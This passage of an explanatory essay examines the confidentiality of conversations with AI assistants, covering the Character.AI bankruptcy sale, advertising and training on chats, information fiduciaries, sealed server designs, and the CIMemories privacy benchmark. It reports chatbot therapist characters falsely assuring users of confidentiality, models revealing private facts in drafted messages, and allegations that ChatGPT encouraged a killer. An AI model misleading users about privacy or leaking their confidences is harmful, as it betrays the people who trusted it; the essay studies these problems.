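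Several patients sued. Earlier courts had fitted such complaints into other kinds of claim, such as breach of an implied contract. In *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999), Ohio's Supreme Court recognised a separate claim against a doctor or hospital that discloses, without permission, private medical information learned while treating someone. The defendant has a defence if the disclosure was required by law or served an interest that outweighed the patient's. An outsider who induces the disclosure can also be liable, so the law firm could be liable as well as the hospital. The hospital argued that it had confided only in its own lawyers, but the court did not accept that this justified handing over patients' forms in bulk.

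Some of those patients were probably glad to hear about the benefits, but they had given the hospital their details to get treatment, and nobody had asked them about the second use.

*Biddle* would help few users of AI assistants. The duty came from medical treatment, which a general-purpose assistant does not claim to provide. The claim also requires a disclosure, and a company that trains a model or selects advertisements on its own computers may disclose nothing. The English rule against unauthorised *use* looks more promising, but it has a gap for anonymised records. In 1999 England's Court of Appeal considered a plan by the company Source Informatics to pay pharmacists for prescription records without patients' names, so that drug companies could see what each doctor prescribed. The court held that the pharmacists would not breach patients' confidence, because removing the names protected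 the patients' privacy. Five years later, Posner took nearly the opposite view of the Chicago abortion records.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which have posed as therapists or doctors. About 12 million people used it each month, typically for two hours a day, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Several families had sued the company over suicides and other harm to users. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell all or most of its assets.

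Users had reason to think their conversations would stay private. The U.S. Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, told the court that when users asked about privacy, the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space". *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test, reported by the Consumer Federation of America, in which the five most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters all told the researcher that the conversation was confidential.

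The company's written policy told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed their information to pass to a new owner if the company was sold. The Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on July 1, while looking for a buyer.

Most users will have seen the chatbot's promise but not the policy. In *Heppner*, prosecutors relied on Claude's statement that it was not a lawyer. If a chatbot's answers can count against a user, they should also count against the company that runs it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answers and made it compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

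American bankruptcy law gives more weight to the privacy policy. Since 2005, a bankrupt company that promised not to transfer customers' data to outsiders has been able to sell it only if the sale is consistent with that promise, or if a judge approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed to advise the court. The rule therefore protects customers less when the company promised them less. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but he ordered one in November, and the Trustee's office chose the privacy expert Lucy Thomson.

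By then the company had an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*) reported that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it used the data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

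Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale in late November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts were for sale, including over 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. The buyer could have ignored deletion requests or resold the data. The attorneys general argued that bankruptcy did not free the company from state privacy laws, or from the federal rule against sharing the data of children under 13 without a parent's permission. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

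Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction on December 1 with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The purchase includes the app, the brand and the AI models, and the price is less than two dollars per American account. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and that the licence does not cover user data.

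Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the buyer, but the accounts and associated data of users under 18 will not. The court had not approved either deal by December 5. It was due to consider them on December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to complete both around the end of the month.

Character.AI says this is not a sale to a "data buyer", because the new owner will keep the service running. That is a reasonable point, since many users would be upset to lose characters they had talked to for years, but keeping the service running does not limit what the owner may do with the conversations later. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to high privacy standards, but that promise is weaker than a court order that users or states could enforce.

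Withholding the minors' data is a real concession, made after the states objected. It does not protect an adult who told a therapist character about wanting to die, although the attorneys general had asked to exclude such conversations too. It may also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

The models are a further difficulty. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that the company trained its models on users' conversations, so the buyer may get some of the value of the children's chats without getting the chats. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models it built with data collected from young children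 through its Kurbo app. But the models are a large part of what Smirks and Pangs is paying for, and a bankruptcy court must also consider the company's creditors.

### Medical practices and 23andMe

Doctors often sell their practices, and patients' records normally go to the buyer. HIPAA allows this without each patient's permission, but only if the buyer is subject to HIPAA or will be after the sale. The American Medical Association has advised doctors to tell patients about the transfer and let them have their records sent elsewhere. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer who sells a practice to write to every client. Clients can then take their files, and the lawyer may presume consent only after ninety days without an objection.

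In these sales the buyer takes on the seller's duties along with the secrets. Character.AI's buyer will take on a professional's duties only if the court or some other law imposes them. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set out nine conditions for anyone acquiring users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of them.

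The sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe shows that a bankruptcy court can get privacy commitments from a buyer. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding the genetic data of about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling the data without each customer's consent. That June, a judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit run by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of 23andMe. The non-profit agreed to follow the existing privacy policy, to let customers delete their data and to email them before the sale closed. About 1.9 million customers had already asked 23andMe to delete their data.

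The case was unusually favourable because the buyer's leader had run the company before and several states have laws specifically about genetic data. Few laws specifically cover conversations with a chatbot. The model bill from the three advocacy groups would have forbidden the sale of Character.AI's chats outright, but users would also have lost their histories when the company failed.

A less drastic rule would copy the rule for lawyers. The new owner would have to accept the old owner's promises in a form users could enforce, and users would have ninety days' notice to download or delete their conversations. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that data should go to a buyer only if users opt in. Under the rule for lawyers, a client who ignores the notice loses the chance to object, but an opt-in rule would protect people who never read their email.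 For conversations this intimate, Saubestre's version seems better, even if it lowers the sale price.

### Advertising

An advertiser can profit from a confidence without reading it. In 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, of sharing users' information with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies after promising to keep it private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had signed up and told it that some had been in therapy before. Facebook then found similar people and showed them BetterHelp's advertisements.

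The fact that someone had sought therapy was revealing enough, even though patients' conversations with their therapists were not shared. BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $7.8 million for customer refunds, and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising.

Much of the FTC's case depended on broken promises. A company that announces it will use conversations for advertising is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC also argued that using health information without clear consent was unfair, but the case settled before any court ruled on that argument.

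AI companies have since made different choices about advertising. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. A person who talks to it about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and sexual orientation.

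In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It chose the ads partly by the topic of the conversation. The company said advertisers would not see people's chats, users could turn personalisation off, and no ads would appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. The same month, Anthropic said Claude would remain ad-free, partly because people discuss personal things with it.

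OpenAI's promise not to show chats to advertisers is valuable, but advertisers can still learn about users. If a lender's advertisement appears only in conversations about debt, the lender learns that everyone who clicks on it was discussing debt. The promise also does not address the objection from agency law that the company profits from the confidence even if nobody else learns it. A dignitary theorist would ask whether the user had agreed to this particular use, and a free plan that clearly explains it comes closer to agreement than a clause in a privacy policy.

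### Training and personalisation

Personalisation from saved chats is usually easier to defend. A doctor who remembers a patient's divorce and asks about it at the next visit uses a confidence to serve the person who confided it. An assistant that remembers the same thing may serve the user in a similar way, although it can embarrass someone who shares an account.

Training on conversations is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumers' conversations unless the consumers opt out. Under the rules Google described in 2025, it could use consumers' chats with its Gemini assistant to improve its services unless they changed a setting. For up to three years, it could keep chats that human reviewers had read, even if the user deleted them.

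An AI provider could compare training on users' conversations to professional experience. Doctors learn from every patient and aren't expected to get consent for it. Lawyers may use what they learn in practice for later clients, and HIPAA lets hospitals use records to teach staff and improve their own care.

The comparison is somewhat persuasive for common knowledge, such as how people describe panic attacks. But a surgeon does not keep a transcript of every consultation, and cannot sell the experience to another company in a bankruptcy. Smalley mentions that Google offered $10 million for the personal data of employees at Spirit Airlines, another bankrupt company, to train models. Removing names would help, as it did in the Source Informatics case, but Saubestre points out that detailed chats can identify people even without names.

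It is therefore best to ask users for separate consent before training on their confidences, rather than treating training as part of the service. An opt-out is weaker evidence of consent, because a user who never opened the settings has not made a choice.

### OpenAI's argument from consent

In 2026 a ChatGPT user sued OpenAI in California, claiming that it had wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI asked the judge in August to dismiss the case, arguing that she had consented to terms informing users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties" (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

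This is a common defence in privacy cases, but it is awkward for OpenAI, whose head has said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI had argued that giving users' conversations to the newspaper's lawyers would invade the users' privacy.

The two positions are not quite contradictory. A patient who lets a hospital send records to an insurer has not agreed to let it send them to a newspaper, and a ChatGPT user can likewise accept some disclosures and not others. But OpenAI's opponents will probably quote the broad version of its argument. Rakoff had already decided that Anthropic's terms left Heppner with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. If a court agrees that ordinary users consented to disclosure to third parties, opposing lawyers will say that those users gave up confidentiality too. A company that wins a privacy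 case this way could therefore weaken its customers' claims to confidentiality in later cases.

A judge could avoid that result by asking what the user agreed to and for what purpose. Permission to send a prompt to a company that helps run the service would then not count as permission to use the prompt for advertising, or as an admission that the prompt was never private.

### Information fiduciaries

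In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed a more general answer, that the law should treat some online companies as "information fiduciaries". People depend on these companies, cannot see how they use personal data, and share that data because the companies invite their trust. Doctors and lawyers owe special duties for similar reasons. Balkin later described the duties of information fiduciaries as confidentiality, care and loyalty.

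Balkin also had a constitutional reason. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records that showed what doctors prescribed, for violating freedom of speech. An internet company could make a similar argument against a privacy law. But nobody thinks a doctor has a free-speech right to sell a patient's secrets, because the doctor learned them in a relationship of trust. If the company has the same kind of relationship with its users, a state has more room to regulate it.

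Balkin wanted online companies to owe their users less than a doctor owes patients. They could still make money from data and show advertisements, but they could not manipulate or betray the people who trusted them. This standard seems to suit an AI assistant better than a search engine, since the assistant replies to a person's troubles and often asks for more detail. It would also supply part of what Robbins found missing, a confidant with enforceable duties.

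Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Khan later chaired the FTC when it brought the BetterHelp case. The paper points out that directors of an American company already owe duties to its shareholders. If a company earns its money by keeping people online and selling advertisers access to them, loyalty to users will often reduce its earnings. Khan and Pozen expected companies to resolve the conflict by interpreting their duties to users narrowly. Users would then feel safer but gain little protection, and legislators might neglect stronger measures, such as reducing the companies' market power.

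Balkin replied that shareholders are entitled only to profits made lawfully. A company that spends money to comply with a pollution law does not betray its shareholders, and a statute could likewise put duties to users ahead of duties to shareholders. He was right about the legal conflict, since hospitals owned by shareholders already owe duties to their patients.

The practical objection is harder to dismiss. A hospital is mostly paid for treating patients, so it can often serve both them and its shareholders. But a company that depends on advertising has a constant reason to test the limits of its duty. The objection is therefore weaker for an assistant that people pay for, though a subscription company may still want to train on their conversations.

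Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such companies must weigh shareholders' profits against other people's interests, which may make them freer to protect users at some expense to profits. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so users could not invoke it if the company exploited their confidences.

Khan and Pozen's argument is stronger against a vague duty of loyalty than against specific rules. Directors might persuade themselves that showing a targeted advertisement for debt relief to someone in debt is loyal. They would find it much harder to get around a law against using private conversations to select advertisements.

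### Secrecy against courts only

If a state created a privilege like the one in Kolodin's bill, it should still cover conversations the company has used for its own purposes. In the Phoenix custody example, the privilege would belong to the father, and he should not lose it because the company broke a duty to him, just as a client does not lose it when a thief copies the lawyer's files. The law should also forbid the company to exploit the conversation. If the company did so anyway, the father could claim the profit, as a client can from a disloyal agent.

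The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be unable, or legally forbidden, to access protected conversations. A legal ban on all access would go further than necessary. It would stop a reviewer from reading a threat like Van Rootselaar's, and might stop the company from fixing a fault the user had complained about. A doctor may read a patient's file, discuss it with a colleague helping with the case and, if someone is in danger, act on it. A provider could be allowed to do the equivalent. It would need the user's separate consent to train on the conversations, and it could not use them for advertising or sell them, except to a successor that took on the same duties.

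## Assistants whose operators cannot read the conversation

A legal ban on exploiting conversations works only if the provider obeys it, and users can rarely tell whether it does. A few companies have built assistants whose conversations they say they cannot read, so they would have nothing to exploit. The best documented of these systems is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. It handles requests to Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when they are too demanding for the device.

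End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, cannot fully protect a conversation with an assistant whose model runs in a data centre, because some computer there has to hold the words in readable form. Apple's solution is to seal that computer so that its operator cannot read the data it processes. The general name for this design is a *trusted execution environment*.

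### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Suppose the father in Phoenix asks his iPhone whether his shaking hands are a sign of withdrawal, and the phone passes the question to the cloud. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens next:

1. The phone asks the data centre for a few servers that are free. A relay that another company operates hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the father.
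2. Each server provides a signed statement of the software it is running, called an *attestation*. The phone compares this with a public log of Apple's releases and rejects any server that does not match.
3. The phone encrypts the question so that only the servers it has just checked can read it. The equipment that carries the question to them does not have the keys.
4. A server decrypts the question, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data.
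5. Whenever a server restarts, it discards the keys to its own storage, so nobody can read anything left there by mistake.

Apple also left out the tools technicians normally use to look inside a server. Nobody can log in remotely, and there is no general-purpose log, only a fixed set of measurements that Apple reviewed in advance. An engineer fixing an outage therefore cannot read the father's question, even by accident.

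If his ex-wife's lawyer subpoenaed Apple, the company would have no chat log to hand over. As the International Center for Law & Economics points out, a court generally cannot make a provider produce what the provider cannot access. A preservation order like the one against OpenAI would also be much harder to carry out. OpenAI only had to stop deleting chats it could already read, whereas Apple would have to write new software to keep them, and phones would reject that software until it appeared in the public log.

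*AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, a commentary on OpenAI's plans, warns that the law could force a provider to do that for future conversations. It concludes that technical protections will probably need legal protection to last.

### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the software for every release, along with some of the source code and a virtual server that researchers can run on a Mac. Researchers can therefore examine whether the software keeps users' questions, and phones can check that a server is running that software. Apple cannot remove a release from the log without leaving a trace. But it allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so until then phones may trust software that no outsider has examined.

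The father has to take other parts on trust. The attestation depends on keys inside the server's chips, so it is worthless if someone has extracted them. His phone checks the attestation, but Apple also writes the phone's software. Apple takes detailed images of server components during manufacture and has an outside observer monitor the checks at the data centre. An independent auditor has also examined Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, but the father cannot repeat any of these checks.

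Researchers have broken sealed hardware before, usually by getting physical access to a machine or by measuring side effects of its work, such as timing. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server while it is processing a request. The company tries to make such attacks too expensive to carry out on many servers. It also tries to prevent attackers from targeting a chosen person, by keeping the user's identity from the equipment that assigns servers. These protections don't guarantee that nobody could ever read a conversation, but spying on the father in particular would take a broad attack that someone would probably notice.

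Software can fail too. In July 2026 the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj described a missing check in the code that starts up Apple's servers. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Selmanaj found the flaw with Apple's public research tools and used it to write files with the highest level of access. He then redirected the server's telemetry, or measurements of its work, to his own machine. Apple paid him $150,000. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the diverted data related to the AI requests the server was handling.

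The discovery supports Apple's decision to publish the software, since an outsider found a flaw that the company's own staff had missed. It also shows that a phone can correctly confirm that a server is running the published software even when that software is unsafe.

Users also have to trust more companies than before. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres, on chips from NVIDIA and Intel. Apple says it does not rely on those chips' sealing alone. For parts that could leak users' data, it says it requires attestations that trace back to at least two independent suppliers, so that one dishonest or compromised supplier is not enough to expose that data. The Google servers were to gain the full set of protections gradually over the summer of 2026. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple would keep running its own servers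 alongside them, and that the companies had not disclosed which Google regions were involved.

### Meta's Incognito Chat

In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a similar mode for its assistant on WhatsApp and in the assistant's own app. Conversations disappear by default, and Meta says it cannot read them while they last. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) called it the most significant structural move in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. Swire is the law professor who suggested the narrower AI privilege.

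Meta's launch is surprising because the company uses conversations with its ordinary assistant to choose advertisements. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* argues that the design deserves to be taken seriously because it limits what Meta can know, sell and hand over later. A privacy policy is easy to write and change, so a design that gives up something valuable to the company is better evidence that it is serious about privacy.

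Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the design's protection either stop the system from working or become publicly discoverable. WABetaInfo's *Mark Zuckerberg announces Incognito Chat with Meta AI on WhatsApp* reports that the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits have audited the system.

But an audit covers only the software the auditors saw, and users need some way to know that the company is still running it. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that another security firm, Secorizon, examined 40 sections of the outside verification records in May. Thirty had not moved past their initial state and ten had not been set up. This raises doubts about whether the outside check was working when Meta launched the product, although it does not show that Meta could read anyone's conversation. Without a working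 check, users were relying mainly on Meta's word.

### What stays exposed

The father's phone may still hold a copy of his question, even though Apple's servers do not store it. His ex-wife's lawyer can demand any copy he still has, as AdventHealth's lawyers did with Jennifer Kamrass's therapy messages. The FBI found Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude in his home, so prosecutors would have had those documents even if Claude's operator had been unable to read the conversations.

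A sealed system removes one source of evidence, but it doesn't give users a right to withhold what they said. Even if no copy exists, the lawyer can ask the father under oath what he told the assistant, and without a privilege the father would normally have to answer.

In another respect, this design protects more than a privilege would, because no exception to a privilege would let a court obtain a log that never existed. The judge deciding where the seven-year-old should live could not get one from Apple, however good the reason.

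An assistant's memory can also expose confidences. If the server deletes everything, an assistant that remembers last week's conversation must keep its notes somewhere else. If it keeps them on the father's phone, his opponents can demand them from him, and if the provider keeps them in readable form, a court can order the provider to produce them.

Outside tools can expose more than the conversation itself. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) reported that Apple's upgraded assistant needs deep access to personal data to run errands across apps. Suppose the father asks it to book an appointment at an addiction clinic. The clinic then has that information, and the booking service and anyone who shares his calendar may have it too, even if the assistant's operator cannot read the conversation.

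Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple's claim to keep nothing can be true if its servers only answer questions, but not if Apple also trains models on users' data, because training retains information from that data. A provider therefore cannot both keep a conversation sealed and train on it, unless the user separately sends a copy for training. Anything a user or the system sends to human reviewers also leaves the sealed server.

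### Shorter retention and other promises

Most assistants offer weaker protections, which are easy to mistake for a guarantee that the operator cannot read the conversation. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which a user can open only with a four-digit PIN or the phone's unlocking method. The lock protects a conversation from someone who borrows the phone or sees the screen (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*). OpenAI handles locked chats the same way as other chats and stores them for as long. It does not train on conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps data from temporary Gemini chats for up to 72 hours, according to Techyes' *Meta ai incognito chats* (2026).

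| Arrangement | Can the provider read the conversation? | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT locked chat | Yes | The whole conversation, like other saved chats |
| ChatGPT Temporary Chat | Yes | Possibly a copy, for up to 30 days |
| Gemini temporary chat | Yes | Data for up to 72 hours |
| Zero-retention contract | Yes, while processing it | Nothing after processing |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | No, if the design works | No log on its servers |
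| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | No, if the design works | Nothing after the reply |

Short retention is useful because a custody dispute can start months after a conversation, when a copy kept for 72 hours no longer exists. However, a court can order the provider to keep such copies, as happened with ChatGPT's temporary chats in the *New York Times* case.

Zero-retention contracts go further, but they are mostly for businesses, and a customer normally cannot check whether the provider has discarded a prompt. If the provider has kept it, the customer can sue, which most consumers cannot do. A sealed server complements this remedy by making a breach harder to commit.

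A promise not to train on conversations prevents one secondary use of the log but does not stop a court from obtaining it. Even that promise is not standard for consumers. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy officers, reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that every major provider now trains on consumers' chats by default.

OpenAI has said it wants to go much further. During the fight over the 20 million conversations, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that its "long-term roadmap" included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages. This would encrypt messages on the user's device and make them inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". The company gave no date. A year later, locked chats provide neither end-to-end encryption nor a separate encrypted store, so OpenAI does not appear to have implemented the plan yet.

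Carrying it out would take more than encrypting saved chats, because the model would still have to read each message to answer it. If the model ran on OpenAI's ordinary servers, the company could see new messages as they arrived, and only the stored history would be secret. To make conversations fully inaccessible, OpenAI would need sealed servers like Apple's, or a model that runs on the user's device. *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* notes that the company would also find it harder to train on conversations, remember things for users and show some kinds of advertising.

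### Testing what assistants repeat

These measures all limit who can read a conversation, but even a perfectly sealed server would not stop the assistant from telling someone what it has learned. For example, the father might later ask it to write to his daughter's school about a change of address, and it might explain in the letter that he is moving because he has been drinking since his separation.

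*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens. It builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. The same fact can therefore be appropriate to share in one setting and not in another. For example, a patient's blood pressure belongs in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

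The researchers invented ten people and gave each an average of 147 personal facts about matters such as health, debts, legal troubles and relationships. Each person also had about 46 tasks, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan. To decide which facts belonged in the message for each task, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and counted only the facts on which all the judgments agreed. An average task had about 7 facts that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out.

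Each model received all of a person's facts as its memory and wrote the message for each task five times. Another model then checked which facts the messages had stated. The researchers calculated two scores:

- *Violations* are the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them.
- *Completeness* is the share of necessary facts that it included.

Both scores are needed, because a model that reveals nothing would have no violations and be useless.

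| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some of the mistakes were glaring. A message to a landlord mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, a message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus, and a letter to an employer's benefits coordinator included the case number of a divorce. More often, the messages covered the right subject but in too much detail. GPT-5's message to a financial aid office included most of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14 percent of the financial facts it should not have had.

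The violation scores do not mean that GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages. They count a fact as leaked if it slipped out even once in many attempts. If a model has a probability p of revealing a certain fact in each message, the probability that it does so at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

On average, each fact was inappropriate to share in roughly 26 tasks, or 130 messages at five attempts per task. A model that leaked a given fact only once in 500 messages would still have about a 23 percent chance of leaking it at least once in those 130. GPT-5's score was 0.1 percent after one task and 9.6 percent after forty, and it reached 25.1 percent only when the model wrote each message five times. But the cumulative figure is what matters for someone who uses an assistant every day for years, since one letter to the wrong person may be enough to cause harm.

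The obvious remedies did not work well either. When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only what was strictly required, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Larger models did better, but only up to a point. Letting a model reason before answering was more promising, because it reduced violations with hardly any loss of completeness. Adding more irrelevant private facts to GPT-5's memory made it leak more without making its messages more complete, which is an argument for assistants that remember less.

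The test has limits. The people were invented, the models wrote single messages instead of holding conversations, and the researchers judged GPT-5 against a standard that GPT-5 itself had supplied. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may disclose less, but improvement isn't guaranteed. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark to show that further training meant to make a model more helpful can make it worse at withholding private facts. In one example, a model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

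An assistant with memory can also reveal something the user never told it. If someone mentions giving up wine in one conversation and asks about folic acid in another, the assistant might conclude that she is pregnant and plan her work trips around the pregnancy in a message her manager reads. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents a benchmark for such hidden risks across sessions. These risks are hard to prevent by marking individual facts as private, because the facts may not be sensitive on their own.

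### Rules for the assistant's discretion

Some of the rules that companies publish for their models' behaviour concern personal information. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, which mainly protects people other than the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes individual privacy among the many values Claude should weigh. Rules this general leave the model to decide whether a landlord needs to know about a suspended licence, and the models tested in *CIMemories* often made such decisions badly.

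Agents, which act for a user instead of just answering, need more specific limits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes some for its always-on agents, which work across the apps a user connects. Users can set their own rules for an agent, and a separate check takes place before it acts. The simplest protection would be to show the user any message containing a health, legal or financial detail before the agent sends it. Few messages should contain such details, so even someone who sends fifty a day should rarely have to review one.

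Separating memories also helps, and it doesn't rely on the model's judgment. ChatGPT can use what it learns from new messages in a locked chat in other locked chats but not in ordinary ones, so a user who discusses an affair only in locked chats has less reason to fear that ChatGPT will mention it when drafting a letter to a bank. The separation does not cover anything ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat.

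If an AI assistant tells a landlord about a user's suspended licence, the user may have no clear remedy, unlike the client of an indiscreet lawyer. The user could even face an argument that the disclosure waived a privilege. A legislature that protects conversations with assistants should therefore provide that an assistant's mistake does not waive the user's privilege.

### When nobody can give a warning

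The main objection to an assistant whose conversations the company cannot read is that the company cannot warn anyone of danger, as therapists must after *Tarasoff*. OpenAI's reviewers had the chance to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police, but they would have had nothing to read if the company had been unable to access the conversations. Christakis and Swire express this objection as "cannot read, cannot moderate", according to the summary of their paper published by the Cross-Border Data Forum.

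The objection also applies to the assistant's conduct. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system if even its maker cannot see what users asked. The families in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits say that ChatGPT encouraged the killer, and are relying on logs to prove it. If the killer had used a sealed assistant and deleted everything from her devices, the families might never have learned what it told her. A company could then benefit from not knowing what its assistant said, which Christakis and Swire call "no knowledge, no liability".

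The model can still read the conversation even if the company cannot. In Incognito Chat, automated moderation continues inside the sealed environment. The assistant can give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, urge someone to call a doctor, or refuse to help plan an attack. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise. Similarly, the seal of confession lets a Catholic priest urge a penitent to go to the police but not report the confession himself.

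This is a good reply for users who are a danger mainly to themselves and still want help. It reaches them sooner than a reviewer could, and they may be more willing to ask for help if they know that nobody else is listening. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was not to report adults who were at risk only of self-harm, so such adults would lose little under a sealed system.

Giving a user a phone number does little to protect a person the user intends to kill. A number from a chatbot would probably not have stopped Prosenjit Poddar, and the chatbot could not have called Tatiana Tarasoff to warn her.

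A provider could instead program the sealed system to send an alert when it detects a serious threat. If the provider published that part of the software, as Apple publishes its own, outsiders could examine the rule for sending alerts, unlike the private thresholds companies use today. But a human reviewer would need to see part of the conversation to catch false alarms, so the provider could no longer promise that nobody would read it. A government could also demand that the provider extend the alerts to drug use or political protest, which would require a smaller software change than creating the first alert.

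A less intrusive option is to leave the decision with the user. The assistant could offer to connect a frightened user to a crisis counsellor, or to message a friend the user had chosen in advance, and send nothing without permission. This approach would miss people who have already made up their minds, but many others are still undecided when they start the conversation.

Researchers can test whether an assistant encourages violence without reading real users' chats, by posing as users in distress and recording what it tells them. Regulators could require such tests before a company offers a sealed mode and again whenever the model changes. Users could also keep copies of their chats on their own devices, and they or their estates could choose to give those copies to a researcher or a court.
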